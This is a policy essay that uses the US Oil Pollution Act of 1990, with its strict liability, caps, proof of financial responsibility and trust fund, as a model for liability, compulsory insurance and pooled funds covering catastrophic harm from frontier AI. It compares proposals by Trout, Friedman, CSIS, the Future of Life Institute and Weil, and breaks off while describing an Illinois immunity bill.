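# The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 as a model for AI liability

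## How the Oil Pollution Act makes spillers pay

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a U.S. federal law, determines who pays when oil spills into American waters. The owner or operator of the ship or facility is liable whether or not anyone was careless, but in most cases the law caps that liability. Owners or operators of ships and some facilities must show in advance that they can pay up to a set amount. A federal trust fund, funded mainly by a tax on oil, pays for clean-up and for losses above the cap.

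Writers on AI policy have proposed laws with similar parts, arguing that an AI company could cause more harm than it could pay for. Most took these parts from the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US nuclear liability law. Fewer have looked at the Oil Pollution Act as a model. Much of its effect depends on details such as who must carry insurance, how much they must carry, and what conduct removes the limit on liability.

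### The Exxon Valdez and the rule of 1851

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had considered bills for a single federal oil spill law on and off since 1976, but the House and Senate did not agree on one until after the spill. The final text passed the Senate 99 to 0 and the House 360 to 0, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August 1990.

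The oldest law in the field, the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, lets a shipowner who can prove that it did not know of the problem beforehand limit all claims to the value of the ship at the end of the voyage, plus any freight still owing. Congress wanted to protect American shipping against rivals whose own countries limited liability in similar ways. Because the ship is valued after the accident, the owner owes less when the damage to the ship is worse, and a tanker that has broken up on the rocks is worth almost nothing. When the Torrey Canyon spilled more than 100,000 tons of crude into the English Channel in 1967, the clean-up cost about $8 million, but the formula set the limit at $50, the value of the one remaining lifeboat.

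The 1851 rule still applies to other accidents. The owner and manager of the container ship Dali invoked it in April 2024, when they asked a federal court to limit their liability for the collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge to about $43.6 million. If too little is left for injury and death claims, the current U.S. Code requires the owner to increase that share to $420 per ton of the vessel. Congress set the 1851 rule aside for oil pollution in the 1990 Act, whose liability section applies "notwithstanding any other provision or rule of law".

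### Who is liable, and for what

The statute calls the liable person the responsible party. For a ship, this means anyone who owns it, operates it or holds it on demise charter, an arrangement in which the charterer takes over the whole vessel and runs it as its own. For an onshore facility or a pipeline, it means the owner or operator, and for an offshore oil facility, the holder of the lease or permit for that piece of seabed. Whoever was responsible for a leaking well just before it was abandoned stays responsible. A company may buy insurance or get another firm to promise reimbursement, but it cannot transfer the liability itself. A bank with a mortgage on the ship is not liable so long as it leaves the management to others. The owner of the cargo is not liable either, except for oil in single-hull tankers, which may no longer carry oil in US waters.

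Liability under the Act is strict, meaning that a party is liable for harm it caused even without proof that it was careless. The liability provisions do not use the word "strict". Congress tied the standard to an older statute, the Federal Water Pollution Control Act. The Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* (2022) cites a 1990 congressional report stating that liability under the older statute had repeatedly been held "strict, joint and several". Joint and several liability lets a claimant collect the whole sum from any one responsible party, who can then sue the others for their share. In practice, a claimant has to show where the oil came from and what the spill cost, but not how the accident happened.

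A spill is not even necessary. A substantial threat of one is enough to make the responsible party liable for the cost of averting it. Where oil does escape, the party owes removal costs, meaning the expense of containing and cleaning up the oil, to the governments that incur them and to private persons whose work fits the national response plan. It also owes six kinds of damages:

- injury to natural resources, which only federal, state, tribal or foreign trustees can claim
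- damage to real or personal property, for those who own or lease it
- loss of subsistence use, for people who live off the fish or game, whoever owns it
- lost taxes, royalties, rents and fees, for governments
- lost profits and earning capacity, for anyone
- the extra cost of public services such as fire protection, for states and local governments

The fifth item is broad enough that a hotel left empty by an oiled beach can claim its lost profit without owning any of the beach. For natural resources, Congress set damages as the cost of restoring or replacing what the oil destroyed, plus the loss in value until that is done, plus the cost of assessing the damage. The list does not include bodily injury or death. A deckhand burned in the fire that starts a spill has to sue under other law, and the 1851 limit may still apply there.

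The responsible party has a defence only if it proves that the spill was caused solely by an act of God, an act of war, the act of a third party, or some combination of these. An act of God must be a natural event so exceptional that no care or foresight could have prevented its effects, so ordinary bad weather does not qualify. The third party cannot be an employee, an agent or (apart from a narrow exception for rail carriage) a contractor, and the responsible party must also show that it took due care and guarded against the foreseeable acts of third parties. Even then, it must pay the claimants first and recover the money from the third party afterwards. A party that fails to report the spill, refuses to cooperate with the clean-up or disobeys an official order without good reason loses all three defences.

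### The cap and how a spiller loses it

The cap, which the statute calls a limit of liability, is the most a responsible party must pay for one incident. For ships, it rises with gross tonnage, a measure of enclosed volume. The amounts for everything except offshore facilities took effect on 23 March 2023 and were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026. The Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) sets the offshore cap. BOEM (2023) raised it to $167.8 million, the most it could without new legislation.

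| Source of the spill | Cap per incident |
|---|---|
| Double-hull tanker over 3,000 gross tons | $2,500 per gross ton, or $21,521,000 if that is more |
| Double-hull tanker of 3,000 gross tons or less | $2,500 per gross ton, or $5,380,300 if that is more |
| Any other vessel, single-hull tankers aside | $1,300 per gross ton, or $1,076,000 if that is more |
| Onshore facility, including pipelines | $725,710,800 |
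| Deepwater port | $725,710,800 (Louisiana Offshore Oil Port: $110,332,600) |
| Offshore facility | $167,806,900 for damages, no cap on removal costs |

For ships and onshore facilities, the cap covers removal costs and damages together, and whatever the owner spends on its own clean-up counts towards it. Owners of offshore facilities pay all removal costs, and only their liability for damages is capped. Interest on claims paid late does not count towards any of these caps.

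The Act originally set the tanker cap at $1,200 per gross ton, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Congress raised it in 2006 to $1,900 for double-hulled tankers and $3,000 for single-hulled ones, and increases since then have been adjustments for inflation. The Coast Guard must review the caps at least every three years and raise them if consumer prices have risen by 3 per cent or more since the last adjustment. Its last calculation used the 2021 price index of 270.970. The 2022 index, which BOEM used for the offshore figure, was 292.655, or 8.0 per cent higher, so the next revision will have to raise the caps by a fair amount.

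A responsible party loses its liability cap if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or the breach of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation caused the spill. This applies whether the party itself, an employee or a contractor was at fault. The party also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill, refuses to give reasonable help with the clean-up, or ignores an official order without good cause.

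A spiller loses the Act's liability cap if its breach of a federal regulation caused the spill, even if the breach was innocent. Ordinary negligence alone does not remove the cap. Federal rules cover much of how owners build and run tankers, so claimants have many possible breaches to look for. This makes the cap much less secure than its dollar amount suggests.

### Proof of ability to pay

Shipowners commonly place each vessel in a separate company that owns nothing else. If the ship sinks, the company loses its only asset and can pay very little of a judgment for hundreds of millions of dollars. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. It therefore has too little reason to prevent the largest harms.

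This is a problem for safety as well as for compensation. Suppose a company has $30 million in assets and a ship that could cause a $400 million spill, and a $1 million precaution would cut the chance of that spill by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $4 million to the world at large (one per cent of $400 million) but only $300,000 to the company, which can lose no more than it has, so the company does not buy it. If the company must carry $150 million of insurance, the precaution saves the insurer $1.5 million in expected claims, and an insurer that can check whether the precaution is in place has a reason to cut the premium by more than the precaution costs. If the precaution cost $2 million, it would still be worth $4 million to the world but only $1.5 million to the owner and insurer together, and the cap would stop them from buying it. Compulsory insurance solves the judgment-proof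 problem only up to the amount of the cover.

Strict liability alone would make the problem worse, by giving owners more reason to shield themselves behind companies with few assets. When Bush signed the Act, he worried that small firms without the means to clean up a large spill might take over the trade from big ones. The Act therefore requires parties to prove, before operating, that they can pay up to a set amount, a requirement called financial responsibility. It applies to nearly every vessel over 300 gross tons that uses a US port, to tankers over 100 gross tons, and to ships of any size that transfer US-bound oil at sea within the exclusive economic zone. The proof must cover the vessel's full liability cap. An owner of several ships needs cover only for the one with the highest cap, so an owner of ten tankers with equal caps needs the same cover as an owner of one.

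To get a certificate, the owner or operator applies to the Coast Guard with evidence of insurance, a surety bond, a guarantee, a letter of credit or enough assets to qualify as a self-insurer. A ship that arrives without a certificate cannot get customs clearance. The Coast Guard may turn it away or detain it, and the government may seize it.

The rules on proving ability to pay are looser for offshore and onshore facilities. An offshore facility that could spill more than 1,000 barrels in the worst case needs proof that it can pay $35 million if it lies beyond state waters, or $10 million if it lies within them. The President can raise the amount to at most $150 million, which is still below the $167.8 million cap on damages, and removal costs are uncapped. The Act requires no proof from onshore facilities, whose cap is $725.7 million. The compulsory cover matches the cap only for ships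 and deepwater ports.

A guarantor is the insurer or other body that backs a responsible party's ability to pay. Claimants can sue a ship's guarantor directly, without first suing a shell company in foreign courts. The guarantor can use any defence the owner would have had, and it can refuse to pay if the owner's wilful misconduct caused the spill. It cannot use most of the defences insurers ordinarily have against their own customers, such as an unpaid premium. In return, it never owes more than the amount it has guaranteed, even when the owner has lost its liability cap. In 1994 the ship insurers' clubs refused to act as guarantors because they objected to direct suits.

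For offshore facilities, a private claimant can sue the guarantor directly only if the responsible party is bankrupt or has failed to pay because of insolvency, though the federal government can always do so. BOEM narrowed the guarantor's liability further in *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility for Federal Oil and Gas Leases* (2026). Its earlier forms made a guarantor liable for any incident that occurred on or before the day the cover ended. Under the new policy, the incident must also begin on or after the day the cover starts, so a new insurer is no longer liable for a leak that was already running when its cover began. The change applies to new cover on revised forms.

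### The Fund

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can pay costs above the cap. Congress created it in 1986 and authorised its use in 1990. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the tax that financed it began in 1990 at 5 cents a barrel on domestic crude and imported petroleum, lapsed at the end of 1994 and came back in 2006. The rate later rose to 8 and then 9 cents, and the tax lapsed again for all of 2019 before returning in 2020. The IRS confirmed in *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) that the tax expired again on 31 December 2025. In June 2026, The Tax Adviser still described it as lapsed.

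The Fund can operate without the tax for now. Its balance grew from $485 million in fiscal year 2006 to $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024. It earned $362 million in interest that year, more than Congress had recently been spending from it. It also receives fines and the money it recovers from spillers.

The tax code provision reproduced in Tax Notes lets the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pay at most $1.5 billion per incident, of which no more than $750 million may go to natural resource claims. Congress raised these limits from $1 billion and $500 million in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023.

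The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills* notes that federal responders can draw on the Fund immediately, without waiting for a lawsuit. Private claimants must first go to the responsible party or its guarantor. If that party denies the claim or leaves it unpaid for 90 days, they can sue or turn to the Fund, but they cannot pursue both for the same costs at once. State governors can go straight to the Fund for their states' clean-up costs, and so can all claimants if officials cannot identify the source of the oil.

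When the Fund pays a claim, it takes over the claimant's rights and can recover the money, with interest and legal fees, from the responsible party, the guarantor or anyone else liable under any law. A responsible party that has paid more than its cap may ask the Fund for the difference, which makes it less risky to start paying before anyone has decided whether the cap applies.

These limits are federal. Congress left the states free to impose additional liability for oil spills, run their own funds and levy their own penalties. A shipowner who has reached the federal cap may still owe more under the law of the state whose coast the spill polluted.

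### A 60,000-ton tanker, three spills

Take a double-hull tanker of 60,000 gross tons. At $2,500 a ton its cap is $150 million, and its guarantor has promised the same amount. Suppose that every cost qualifies under the Act, that natural resource claims stay within the Fund's sub-limit, and that the cargo did not come from a US offshore field (for such cargo the owner pays government removal costs without any cap). If the cap holds, the bill divides like this:

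| Cost of the spill | Owner and guarantor | The Fund | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | nothing | nothing |
| $400 million | $150 million | $250 million | nothing |
| $4 billion | $150 million | $1.5 billion | $2.35 billion |

In the second row, the oil industry as a whole pays for one owner's spill. Raising $250 million takes a 9-cent tax on roughly 2.8 billion barrels. In the third row, the people and governments harmed by the spill bear most of the loss, unless state law gives them a claim against someone who can pay.

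Now suppose the owner loses the cap because a breach of a federal operating rule caused the grounding. Nothing changes for the $100 million spill. For the larger two, the owner owes the full $400 million or $4 billion, but the guarantor still owes only $150 million. If the owner is a company whose only asset was the wrecked ship, the money comes from the same sources as before, and the Fund has a claim for $250 million or $1.5 billion against a company that can't pay. Losing the cap matters when the owner is rich, as BP was after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010.

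Wilful misconduct is worse for the victims than a mere breach of the rules because it lets the guarantor refuse to pay. If the owner also has no money, the Fund would pay the whole $400 million in the middle case, and the unpaid part of the largest case would grow to $2.5 billion.

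## The case for capped liability, compulsory cover and a common fund for AI

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are far richer than a shell company with one tanker, but they can still be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares the possible harm from AI with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. No AI company could pay for a disaster on the scale of the pandemic.

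### A cap above the company's assets

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argued that frontier developers should bear strict, exclusive and limited liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The Oil Pollution Act similarly covers the threat of a spill. Lawmakers could define Critical AI Occurrences by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as biological weapons) or the target (such as critical infrastructure).

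On this view, liability should be strict because the developer can usually prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else, especially as models act with less supervision and their users understand less about how they work. Exclusive liability, also called channelling, makes the developer alone liable for an accident, even if others contributed to it. This reduces litigation and lets insurers use all the money they are willing to risk to cover one party. Trout takes strict liability, exclusive liability and the cap from the Price-Anderson Act.

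A liability cap would normally weaken a company's incentive to take care, but Trout argues that bankruptcy already caps what any company pays. If Congress sets the legal cap well above a developer's assets and requires the developer to insure the full amount, the developer has to pay premiums on losses it could otherwise have left its victims to bear.

In an invented example, a developer has $50 billion to lose, and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $300 billion of harm. A precaution would halve that chance. Premiums equal expected claims, and the insurer can check whether the precaution is in place.

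| Rule | Most that developer and insurer can pay | Expected cost per year | Yearly value of the precaution to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability, no insurance | $50 billion | $50 million | $25 million |
| Cap of $20 billion, fully insured | $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
| Cap of $150 billion, fully insured | $150 billion | $150 million | $75 million |

The precaution is worth $150 million a year to the public. If it costs $60 million, only the developer with the $150 billion cap buys it, and if it costs $100 million, no developer does. A $20 billion cap, which is less than the developer owns, gives it less reason to be careful than having no cap would.

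Trout gives two main reasons for not setting the cap higher. Premiums for unlimited cover of such an uncertain risk would be prohibitive, and he thinks AI's benefits to the public justify keeping cover affordable. He also expects that, beyond some point, more liability would no longer increase spending on safety, so a cap much above $200 billion would make developers scale back their activity rather than take more care. He offers no data for that figure. If developers would respond to the next $150 billion of exposure, as in the example, the cap stops them from paying for a worthwhile precaution.

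### Compulsory cover for catastrophes only

The example also assumes that someone will sell $150 billion of insurance. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) suggests a more modest amount and gives more detail about who the insurer would be. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and could profit if cover became compulsory. The paper states that AIUC did not fund the research.

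He first describes a mandate that he thinks would fail, one requiring a wide range of AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, from any insurer they like. Insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait for claims to come in before studying the risk closely. The largest companies would use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive has no reason to challenge its parent's optimism about safety, or to slow its parent down in a race with rivals.

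Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry cover, and only for named catastrophic risks. The policy would have to cover at least about $2 billion, with no exclusions for critical infrastructure failures or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Captive insurers would not qualify, and the insurer would need a high financial-strength rating.

Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that a few would sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. He sees this as an opportunity for the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they refused, the government could threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool, which would charge developers more.

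A mutual insurer's members pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to watch the others. The insurer can also borrow its members' engineers, who understand the technology. As the only insurer in its market, it would keep most of the benefit of any safety research it funded, whereas competing insurers lose part of that benefit when rivals poach their safer customers.

The evidence for this comes mainly from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurers, employs engineers to inspect plants and sets premiums partly on what they find. The nuclear operators' own mutual requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

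A reactor changes much more slowly than an AI model, though, and critics doubt that insurers can tell a safe developer from a risky one. Trout accepts that this will be hard, but replies that an insurer can refuse cover to a developer that lacks particular safeguards, even if it cannot price them. A crude premium based on the size of the business would still make companies pay something for expanding a dangerous activity.

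Compulsory cover of $2 billion would add little to what victims could collect from the richest AI developers. Anthropic, a frontier developer, has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. For companies that rich, the case for requiring cover has to rest on the insurer's inspections and conditions. If Congress also capped liability at $2 billion, it would probably lower what the leading developers owe, as in the second row of the table. The cap therefore needs to be much higher than the required cover.

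In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect businesses to be able to buy AI cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They expect the worst disasters to still require special arrangements, possibly including a developers' mutual, government backstops and catastrophe bonds. The group includes people from the insurers QBE and Generali and from Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper.

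### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. Reti and Weil set out a version for AI in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). It would work like this:

1. The developer issues a bond through a separate legal entity created for the purpose.
2. Investors such as hedge funds buy the bond, and the entity keeps their money in safe assets as collateral.
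3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium. The coupon includes a surcharge that depends on the developer's score on an independent safety index, which someone would first have to build.
4. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the entity releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the harm, and the investors lose that money. Otherwise they get it back when the bond matures.

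The bond has to define the catastrophe in advance. A court award is an accurate trigger but could take years. A measurable technical event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some threshold, would release the money faster but may not match the harm people suffer. The bond could also pay out when AI losses across the industry pass a set level, which avoids arguments over which company was to blame but weakens each company's reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest a combination in which a technical event moves the money into escrow and a court later confirms who is liable.

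They assume that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would want a further 8 to 12 per cent, four to six times the expected loss, for taking on a risk nobody understands well. The coupon would therefore be 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators made cover compulsory and investors gained confidence.

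On these assumptions, a developer pays five to seven times the expected loss, and more than the 6 to 10 per cent that Trout expects insurers to charge for policies of similar size. Few companies with billions in the bank would pay that much voluntarily. Investors also have reason to worry, because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares along with the bond. The bond's advantage over a weak insurer is that the money is already set aside when the accident happens. A failure to sell the bonds at a plausible price would also be a public sign that investors think the risk is larger than developers admit.

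### Three designs for a common fund

Even $5 billion would pay for only a small part of the damage from a disaster like Hurricane Katrina. Someone has to decide whether victims, the industry or taxpayers bear the losses above the insured amount.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover these risks and charge developers in advance. Any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run. He cites the Price-Anderson Act and the federal terrorism insurance programme as precedents, but criticises how such schemes set their prices. The Price-Anderson fee depended on a nuclear plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower it by running the plant more safely.

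A government agency would price the risk by estimating the cost of various disasters and surveying experts, including the developers, on how likely each one is. It would score their answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that are more common than the respondents as a group predicted. If respondents expect 10 per cent of the group to rate a risk as high and 25 per cent do, those 25 per cent score well. In theory, each person does best by answering honestly as long as most others do too. Developers still have a reason to play down the danger, so the agency could ignore a company's own answers when setting its fee and make sure that most respondents are independent.

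Some of the fees would go back into safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. Under the usual version, if five developers each gave $2 million to a project, the government would raise the total to $50 million. If one developer gave $10 million alone, the government would add nothing. The formula rewards research that several rivals find useful, which no single company has much reason to pay for. If a disaster destroyed the government too, its promise to pay would be worthless, as Trout acknowledges, and the fee would work only as a tax on risk.

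Under Friedman's proposal, if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay the full damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Nothing would be collected in advance. Each company's share would depend on its risk, estimated from measures such as computing power and AI revenue. Friedman models the scheme on the state guaranty associations, which make solvent insurers pay the claims of one that has failed. The risk-weighted shares are modeled on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's charges to US banks for insuring deposits.

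This arrangement could create moral hazard, since a company might take more risks if its rivals will pay for them. Friedman replies that the company would first have to spend everything it has, so it would be no better off than under ordinary law, where the public bears the remaining losses. Rivals, unlike the public, have the expertise to notice dangerous work and the means to press for changes. They might agree on common safety practices or share tools for controlling AI systems, and Congress could exempt such agreements from antitrust law. Friedman would also consider having rivals pay before the failing company goes bankrupt if it were close to a safety breakthrough, perhaps as a loan.

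This plan depends on a handful of companies that could all be in trouble at once. A disaster bad enough to bankrupt one frontier developer would probably lower the others' share prices and might lead governments to halt their work, just when they had to pay. The plan also does nothing unless a court first holds the original company liable.

CSIS favours a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, in which the federal government would pay only after private insurance and an industry pool had run out. Its rough figures, taken from Trout and colleagues, are about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions, which companies would pay into after an accident. CSIS prefers this to the terrorism insurance programme, which it thinks works as a subsidy.

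CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but collect data on AI incidents before setting the amounts. It also wants the statute to define an AI catastrophe precisely and specify who certifies one. As a warning, it cites the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, after which the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a $1.4 billion claim. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, sponsored the report, which also recommends licensing such verifiers.

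A federal layer is harder to defend for AI than for some other risks. Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that private companies develop AI largely for profit, so a state-backed scheme could leave them with the gains and the public with the losses. Trout's fee partly addresses this objection because the companies are charged first, but only if the price derived from the survey is roughly right.

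### Oil law and nuclear law

None of these proposals uses the Oil Pollution Act as its template. Reti and Weil come closest to its insurance rules when they compare compulsory bonds to the liability requirements for offshore drilling, but they do not name the statute. Trout discusses the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund as an example to avoid. He argues that national compensation funds like it create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, because companies pay a fixed tax per barrel however careful they are. In his view, such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation.

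He is right that the tax does nothing to reward care. But the Fund does little to weaken the incentives of a shipowner whose liability cap holds, because the owner pays the same whether or not the Fund exists. The cap itself removes the owner's reason to prevent larger losses.

The Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents, relies first on private insurance, now about $500 million per reactor site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the large commercial reactors must pay into a second layer, up to a fixed sum for each reactor. Because they owe nothing to this layer until an accident happens, each operator has a direct stake in how its competitors run their plants, which a company paying the oil tax doesn't have. The oil fund's advantage is that the money already exists, so responders can draw on it at once. The nuclear pool can survive the failure of a few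 contributors because it covers more than ninety US reactors. An AI pool with five or six members might not, which is a reason to collect at least part of the money beforehand.

For large commercial reactors, the law no longer provides the federal backstop that CSIS describes behind both nuclear layers. The 1957 Act put a federal guarantee directly above the private insurance, but an industry pool, added later, has since replaced it. If the damage exceeds the pool, the statute now commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public, but it sets no money aside.

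The nuclear law also goes further than the oil statute in channelling liability. The operator's insurance and the industry pool cover anyone who may be liable for the accident, including the company that built the reactor. Under the oil statute, the responsible party pays the claimants first but can then pursue others who contributed to the spill. An AI law modelled on the oil statute would let a developer recover money from a customer who had switched off the developer's safeguards. If the law followed the nuclear model, the developer's insurance would cover the customer too, which is simpler for victims but gives the customer less reason to be careful.

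A company loses the oil cap if its gross negligence or breach of a federal safety rule causes the spill. Neither removes the nuclear cap. Trout's plan has no such exception either, which makes the risk easier to insure. The oil approach puts everything a careless company owns at risk, but its test for breaches depends on detailed federal rules, and AI developers have very few of these compared with tanker owners.

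State law can also undo a federal cap. A state may make an oil spiller pay more than the federal limit. The nuclear limit, by contrast, covers all claims from an accident, even though courts take most of the rules for deciding them from state law. If an AI cap left states free to add liability, it would give insurers little certainty. If it bound the states, victims would lose claims they have now, so the compulsory cover and the fund would need to be large enough to make up for that loss.

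### Counterparts

| Oil Pollution Act | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Owner or operator is the responsible party | The frontier developer (Trout) |
| Strict liability for a spill or the threat of one | Strict liability for a catastrophe or a near miss (Trout) |
| Cap, rising with tonnage for ships | Cap well above the developer's assets (Trout) |
| Gross negligence, wilful misconduct or breach of a federal rule removes the cap | No exception in Trout's plan |
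| Proof of ability to pay before operating | About $2 billion or more of catastrophe cover (Trout), or a minimum amount of bonds (AI Frontiers) |
| A company with enough assets may insure itself | No captives (Trout) |
| Guarantor | Developers' mutual (Trout), or the bond's collateral (AI Frontiers) |
| Tax per barrel | Risk-priced fee per training run (Trout) |
| The Fund pays above the cap | Government scheme (Trout), other developers (Friedman), or an industry pool and then federal money (CSIS) |
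| The Fund recovers what it can from the spiller | Payments treated as a loan to the company at fault (Friedman) |
| States may impose further liability | Unsettled; the nuclear law does not allow it above the cap |

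## Rival proposals: unlimited liability, legal immunity and regulation first

Under the Oil Pollution Act, spillers pay without proof of fault, and in return the law limits how much they owe. Some writers on AI want strict liability without the limit. OpenAI backed a bill that would have freed developers from liability for catastrophes if they published safety plans. Other writers think neither courts nor insurers can control the danger, so regulation has to come first.

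### Strict liability without a cap

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill that the nonprofit published in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. It would declare the training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that includes blasting and storing explosives. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which the bill defines as any of the following:

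- the death of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

Deaths and injuries count towards the threshold whether they come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. If a model kills 99 people and causes none of the other harms, the bill does not apply, and the victims' families must rely on ordinary law.

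The bill covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and that control a model capable of catastrophic harm. If one such company builds a model and another improves it, victims can collect the whole sum from either, and the two can then divide it according to how much each contributed. Neither can argue that the model acted on its own. The bill also lacks the oil statute's defences for acts of God, acts of war and acts of third parties.

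Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run or alter it. Under the bill, such a developer is liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model, or any model derived from it, causes within five years of release. The developer cannot recall the weights if it later discovers a danger, so it has to do all its safety work before release.

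The bill exempts cloud providers, toolmakers, universities, ordinary users and businesses that use or resell a frontier model, unless they are frontier developers themselves or are controlled by one. The exemption applies only to claims under the bill, so a hospital that used a model carelessly could still face a negligence suit. The bill also voids contracts that make customers reimburse a developer for its liability.

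The bill does not cap damages, require insurance or create a fund. Its only monetary limit is $5 million per violation on the civil penalties a state attorney general can seek, and that limit does not apply when critical infrastructure is disrupted.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for strict liability on the grounds that frontier AI remains dangerous even with safeguards in place, and that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Under a negligence rule, someone poisoned in an attack planned with a model's help would have to show which decision about training or testing was unreasonable. A companion bill on product liability (Future of Life Institute, 2026) covers more companies but requires victims to prove a defect in the model, which is still hard for outsiders to do.

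The institute also warns that one failure could cause more harm than any insurer can cover, which is a problem for its own bill. If the developer cannot pay the rest, the victims bear it. Unlimited liability alone would not make such a developer careful enough either. In the previous section's example, the uninsured developer valued a precaution at only a sixth of its worth to the public.

That is a reason to require insurance, but not necessarily to cap liability. Trout wants a cap partly because unlimited cover would be too expensive, but a law can limit the insurance without limiting the liability. American states, for example, require drivers to carry a modest amount of car insurance but leave them liable for everything above it. Under the oil statute, a shipowner that loses its cap is liable without limit, but its guarantor still owes only the amount it promised. A cap can get a developer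 to accept compulsory cover for more than it owns. If the required cover is only a few billion dollars, the richest developers give up little in exchange for a cap, and the institute is right to leave the cap out.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Some disasters would kill so many people, or disrupt society so badly, that no court could compensate the victims. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also co-wrote the catastrophe bond proposal, suggested in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts charge developers for the risk of such disasters when a smaller accident reveals it. The developer would compensate the people harmed and also pay punitive damages to reflect the much larger disaster that could have happened.

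Suppose a flaw in a model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that society would value at $10 trillion. The expected cost is $1 billion a year, which the developer will never pay because no court could collect it after such a disaster. The same flaw has a one-in-50 chance each year of causing a smaller accident with $100 million of damage. To make the developer face the full $1 billion a year, a court would have to award $50 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident ($1 billion divided by one-fiftieth). The prospect of that award would give the developer a reason to fix the flaw before either event.

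Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would drop that requirement, because even a careful developer can create risks it will never pay for. A harder problem is that the award in the example is 500 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. The Court has sometimes also considered potential harm, but only to the person suing, not to the public. In 2008 it applied a stricter limit under maritime law, cutting the punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez spill from $2.5 billion to $507.5 million, equal to the compensation.

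A $50 billion award would also bankrupt the hypothetical developer. Weil's proposal therefore needs insurance as much as the others do, and he supports making liability insurance compulsory. Some states bar insurers from paying punitive damages, so their legislatures would have to change that rule as well.

The method also depends on smaller accidents happening first. It works well for a flaw that causes many minor accidents and has a small chance of causing a disaster. But if a model behaves perfectly until it causes a catastrophe, a court would never have the chance to act. Even so, Weil's proposal addresses two kinds of harm that the oil design leaves out, harm above the cap and harm so great that no court would be left to award damages.

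### Immunity for developers that publish safety plans

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026, would have removed much of the liability that Weil wants to increase. As PPC Land (2026) described it, developers of frontier models would not be liable for "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

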